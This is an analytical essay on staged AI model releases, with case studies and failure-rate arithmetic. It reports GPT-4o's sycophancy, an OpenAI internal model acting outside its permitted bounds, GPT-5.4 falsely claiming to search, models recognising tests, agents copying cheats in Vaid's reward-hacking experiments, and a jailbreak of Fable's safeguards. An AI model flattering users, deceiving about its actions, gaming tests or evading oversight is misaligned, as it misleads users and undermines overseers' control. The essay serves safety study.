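OpenAI acted quickly after making its decision. But the rollout took about a day, and OpenAI's two days of close monitoring came after everyone had the update. Google, by contrast, recommends that engineers updating its servers monitor the release before each expansion.

### Why approval cannot detect flattery

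A longer A/B test would probably not have helped. Suppose that one question in ten comes from somebody with a bad plan. The old version points out the flaws, and 40% of these people give it a thumbs up. The new version praises the plan, and 80% do. On all other questions both versions get 70%. Overall approval is then

- old version: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%
- new version: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71%.

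The new version scores four points higher on approval, and the whole gain comes from giving worse advice. Testing it on more people would only make OpenAI more certain of the four-point gain. A tool like Kayenta would rate approval "High", or report a pass if the operator had set it to flag only decreases.

Training had made the problem worse. The April update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company had therefore relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to evaluate it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as a system that had learned to select answers based on whether they would immediately please the customer, not whether they would help.

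In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That helps less with users who never come to regret the flattery, and measuring their satisfaction by how often they return could make the model more flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a symptom of these problems rather than a cause, but either way a rising return rate is weak evidence that users are doing well.

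To measure flattery, testers need a standard other than the user's pleasure, such as a set of plans they already know to be bad. They may also need to compare many conversations, because a person who is told that an idea is brilliant can't easily know that everyone else is being told the same thing. This may be why people in the A/B test liked HH, while the wider public, who could compare screenshots, turned against it within hours.

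OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it called more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG's sycophancy also made it a poor baseline for judging HH, since comparing the two could reveal only the flattery that HH had added. The next default model, GPT-5, was less validating but did not arrive until August.

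Afterward, OpenAI began treating behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is staff judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an "alpha" phase for users who want to try some updates early and give feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The first change matters most because it lets the staff who noticed the problem in April stop a release.

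### Claude's quality faults

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) describes faults that were less dramatic and lasted longer. It traces a month of poor answers from Claude models to three bugs in the systems that run them, rather than to any change in the models themselves.

The first bug began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. The other two arrived with deployments on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the first bug much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic found that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users when each person sends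 many. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have about a 33% chance (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) of having at least one misrouted.

For more than three weeks, Anthropic had something close to an accidental canary release. A small part of its traffic was getting worse service while the rest was unaffected, but nobody was comparing the two. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes two of the company's reasons. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed contradictory. Anthropic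 fixed the first bug on September 4. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

Anthropic promised to use more sensitive tests and run them in more places. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer, and was relying even more on broad evaluations of quality. His criticism seems fair for at least one of the bugs, an error in a compiler (the program that translates code for the hardware), because engineers can specify the correct output exactly.

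Similar complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on April 7.
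- On March 26 it tried to save work by deleting old reasoning when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it told Claude to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

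The first two changes overlapped for 12 days and affected different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Google avoids overlapping canaries to prevent this kind of confusion. Anthropic's employees were using Claude Code throughout, but many ran a version for testing new features, which made them a poor canary group for the public version. An unrelated internal experiment also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since decided that more of its staff should run exactly the version customers run. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it also promised a gradual rollout, a broader set of tests and "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage for a while to give slow problems time to appear.

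### OpenAI's long-running model

The clearest success came from a very small release in 2026, when OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. While monitoring its use, OpenAI saw the model act outside its permitted bounds in ways none of the company's tests had covered, and paused access.

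OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, a simple form of deployment simulation. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But the model does not behave identically each time, so a replay without misbehavior does not prove that a safeguard works. OpenAI restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

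OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, and the first stage did work as intended. But the case also shows that limiting who can use a model does not by itself limit who is affected by its actions. Some of the model's work had reached the public before the pause, and although OpenAI withdrew it quickly, outsiders had already seen it and used it in their own work.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

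| Release | Who had it | Who or what raised the alarm | Time from exposure to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Preview users in over 169 countries | A tester in India, then preview users and journalists | About 10 days, or 12 weeks from the Indian complaint |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Users of the app | Posts on social media | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | A small A/B group, then everyone | Staff testers, then users | About 5 days |
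| Claude, 2025 | At first 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests | Users | 30 days for the first bug |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users of the product | Users | 34, 15 and 4 days |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Some OpenAI staff | Monitoring of internal use | Not published |

Real use exposed the fault every time, often after the developer's own tests had found nothing. This is good evidence for releasing to some users before everyone. Most of the delay came between the first sign of trouble and the developer's recognition of it. Once the developer recognizes a problem, a hosted model is fairly easy to change. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o, whereas Anthropic spent over a week finding the cause of the deletion bug.

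Better metrics would have shortened some of these delays. A sycophancy test might have stopped HH, and a comparison of answers by server might have exposed Anthropic's routing bug while it still affected fewer than one request in a hundred. Better metrics would not have helped Gupta, whose complaint was clear but went to a support agent who didn't know what the product was. OpenAI's testers were closer to the decision, but the company treated their doubts as one opinion to weigh against the data. The long-running model is the only case in which the company evidently listened to the people watching the first stage before it expanded the release.

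However, testers who try every update will often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that let them veto the release each time would also hold back improvements, including safety fixes. OpenAI accepts that drawback under its new rule. How serious it is depends on how often the testers' doubts are unfounded, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure for that in its account of what went wrong.

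## Rare, delayed and irreversible failures

The faults in Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Claude were common enough for users to run into them within days or weeks. A small first group of users may never run into a rarer failure, and even a large group will miss one that depends on something that has not happened yet.

### How rare a failure a canary can detect

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, independently of one another. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

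1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and a canary receives 1% of them, the canary handles 100,000 a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations then has about a 1% chance of appearing in a day of canary use. The canary would have to run for about 300 days, or 30 million conversations, to have a 95% chance of the failure appearing at least once. At full release, the same failure would occur about once a day.

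A canary with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which the same formula gives. If none of n conversations fails, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of p ≈ 3/n at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run with no failures would happen only 5% of the time. After a day with no failures in 100,000 conversations, the limit is 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at full release. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the equivalent result that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

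Real canaries do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that somebody recognizes every failure and that failures are spread evenly among users. A reviewer who catches only half of the failures needs twice as many conversations. If one person's unusual habits cause the daily failure, and the same 1% of users stay in the canary, there is a 99% chance that it never includes that person, however long it runs.

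### Replaying old conversations

A developer can run more trials without exposing more users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that resembles traffic copying but uses recorded requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, sets out the steps. The team picks recent ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Another model then grades them for the known kinds to estimate the rate of each. After the release, the team repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the estimates.

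The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four, it forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about tools and producing banned sexual content. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

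Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while telling the user it was searching. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, which engineers can reduce, and fewer to changes in what people ask. On average, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. But where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases, and developers most need to know about these larger changes before a release.

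OpenAI does not expect replays to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the example service, a failure slightly rarer than that could still happen about 50 times a day, even if each conversation contained only one message. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Each replay also ends after one new reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded or where a long session would have led. OpenAI's early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the estimates.

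Outsiders can try the same thing with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll found that it predicted most failure rates to within a factor of about three. Its predictions were far worse for failures linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, because the collection contains little such work.

### Forecasting from small samples

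In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by estimating the probability that a prompt produces a bad reply. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, and recording one reply as a pass would hide this. A few prompts have much higher probabilities than the rest, and most of the risk often comes from them.

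To make a forecast, they take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score among n prompts should rise roughly linearly with log n, so they fit a line to the ten scores, extend it to a larger n and convert the result back into a probability. Using 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

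A canary could supply the data for such a forecast before each expansion. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method during a deployment to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk, and they tested it on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the sample. In the example service, a forecast of that reach from one canary day would cover 100 million conversations, or ten days of full use.

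But a factor of ten is a wide margin when the failure is serious, and the method underestimated the riskiest prompt about a third of the time. The sample also came from the same source as the prompts it was used to predict. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, so a forecast from an earlier canary may not cover the new prompts.

Other researchers want to generate examples of rare misbehavior directly, so that developers can study it before release. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a set of tests for such methods, no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that draws replies until it has enough bad ones, then trains a model on those. But for a one-in-10-million failure, drawing enough bad replies takes most of the computation.

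### Failures that need something else to happen first

This arithmetic assumes that the failure can already occur. A latent failure, like the one in CrowdStrike's sensor, cannot occur until something triggers it, so a clean record before then is no evidence about what the trigger will do. If the trigger is equally likely to arrive on any day of the year, a two-week rollout has about a 4% chance of including it. For an AI model, the trigger might be a new tool, a news event or the start of the school year. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may account for some of this.

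Other harms build up slowly. Someone may take months to become dependent on a chatbot, but OpenAI ran four successive models in ChatGPT in the eight months that Williams and colleagues studied. A canary release long enough to reveal the harm might last longer than the model stays in use. A developer could instead keep a small random group of users on the old model after the release and compare them for months with users who got the new one, although the group on the old model would have to wait for any improvements.

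A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A canary release is well suited to exposing this kind of hidden fault because its users are real, but someone still has to notice the misbehavior. OpenAI's graders often find deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and they may miss it if later models reason less openly.

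Some failures appear only when many agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no honest solution could pass, and instructed them not to cheat and to report a task they could not complete. The share that cheated was 7% among agents working alone and 94% among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's records cheated too.

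Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and was 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents cheated if at least one neighbor had cheated, compared with 2% if none had.

A canary that picks agents at random would mostly miss cheating that spreads from agent to agent. Suppose only the new version tends to copy cheats, and 1% of agents run it. An agent with six neighbors then has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of having even one neighbor on the new version, so cheating has almost no way to spread. After full release, all six neighbors run it. A developer could test for this better by moving whole teams of agents to the new version together.

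Vaid's experiments don't show how common the problem is in practice. Most of them began with a planted cheat, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times and never copied the cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, no agent cheated.

A staged release can be worthwhile even if it misses such faults, because it limits how many people they can reach and gives everyone else time to prepare, provided that the fault appears before the rollout is complete and somebody uses the time. The delay also has to last. In a report written with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) relays an American developer's finding that by September 2026 a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks about as well as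 Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so restricting it gave defenders a head start of about that length.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

Anthropic showed in June 2026 how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. It had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the order barring foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

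Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a technique that researchers at Amazon had found for getting around Fable's safeguards. The technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1.

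Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing anything new. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had invited the order by describing its products as a kind of weapon.

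Whether or not the order was justified, it could only stop further use. If someone had used Fable to find a flaw on June 10, they would still have known about it after the shutdown two days later. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it can look for past misuse, which could help it warn the victims. OpenAI's pause of its long-running internal model had the same limit, because outsiders had already used some of the model's work.

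### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop people from using it. Stability AI lost that power early, when someone leaked Stable Diffusion 12 days into its hosted release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* reports that users of the anonymous forum 4chan made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* shows that the company was already preparing a public release, so the leak only ended the trial period early.

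Later corrections did not reach copies already in circulation. Stability AI updated the model in July 2023 to prevent some of the most objectionable images, but Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* points out that people can remove the protections, or keep using and building on an older version. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined thousands of downloadable image models, including variants of Stable Diffusion, and found many that people had apparently adapted to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Of the models designed to imitate particular people, 96% targeted women.

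A developer cannot correct an open-weight release afterward, so it has to look for the worst uses beforehand. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss model. They would have learned little from testing the model as released, because attackers can retrain it. So they retrained it themselves as an attacker might, making one version stop refusing dangerous requests and others as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

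OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether hostile training could bring the model to the company's "High" danger level, at which a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below "High". On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

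This is much better evidence for an irreversible decision than a successful trial with cooperative users. But it depends on the training methods OpenAI had in 2025 and on an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. The weights will still be available when methods are better and computing is cheaper. Comparing a new model with those already available can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If every developer adds only a little to the last open model, each release can pass the comparison while the total risk keeps growing.

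The House committees' report of November 2026 describes what recall would involve once companies have built products on open models. It covers Chinese models, which Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor have all adopted. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products that do not disclose where it came from. Those copies are far harder to find than telecommunications equipment, and replacing them can take months. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among the committees' recommendations an "AI bill of materials", a record of the components in an AI system. This would help a company find a faulty model in its own products, but nobody could compel every user to keep one. Much of the report is about rivalry with China, but an American model would be just as hard to recall.

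The committees still want the United States to build its own open models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them. Companies choose open models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the work. Openness also spreads power, makes audits easier and brings in more points of view. Solaiman argues that a system built with few points of view is more likely to work worse for some groups than for others.

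The permanence of open weights benefits people who depend on them. Fable's customers lost access to the model in one evening because of a government order, whereas nobody could have switched off a model running on their own machines. A company that runs an open model can also canary each new version on its own users and return to the old one if something goes wrong. This protects its service but does not stop people who downloaded the model to misuse it. Releasing open weights is therefore easiest to defend when hostile testing finds no route to catastrophic harm and society can detect and punish the likely misuse afterwards.

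### When one failure is too many

How much a staged release helps depends on how bad a single failure is. Suppose that a service has N conversations a day, that a share s of them go to the new version, and that the developer takes d days after the first failure to notice it and stop. The expected number of failures by then is roughly

1 + s × N × p × d.

At 10 million conversations a day, a model that fails once in every 100,000 would produce about 501 failures under a full release if the delay were five days, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o. A 1% canary would produce about 6, which is an excellent result if each failure is a bad answer that the user can ignore.

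A canary release reduces only the number of failures after the first. The first failure still happens however small the canary group is, and if the developer ends the canary too early, it happens after the full release. Limiting later failures is not enough if a single one could help someone cause mass deaths.

Trials alone cannot rule out such a failure either. The example service would handle 3.65 billion conversations a year. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one a year would take about 11 billion conversations without a failure, or three years of full use. Developers therefore need other evidence before the first stage begins. They might show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after hostile training, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss, or that a separate barrier would contain the harm if the model failed.

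A developer that can tolerate individual failures should therefore rely on staging to reduce expected harm. A developer that cannot tolerate them should require separate evidence of safety before any release, even to 1% of users, and can then use a canary to find ordinary faults.
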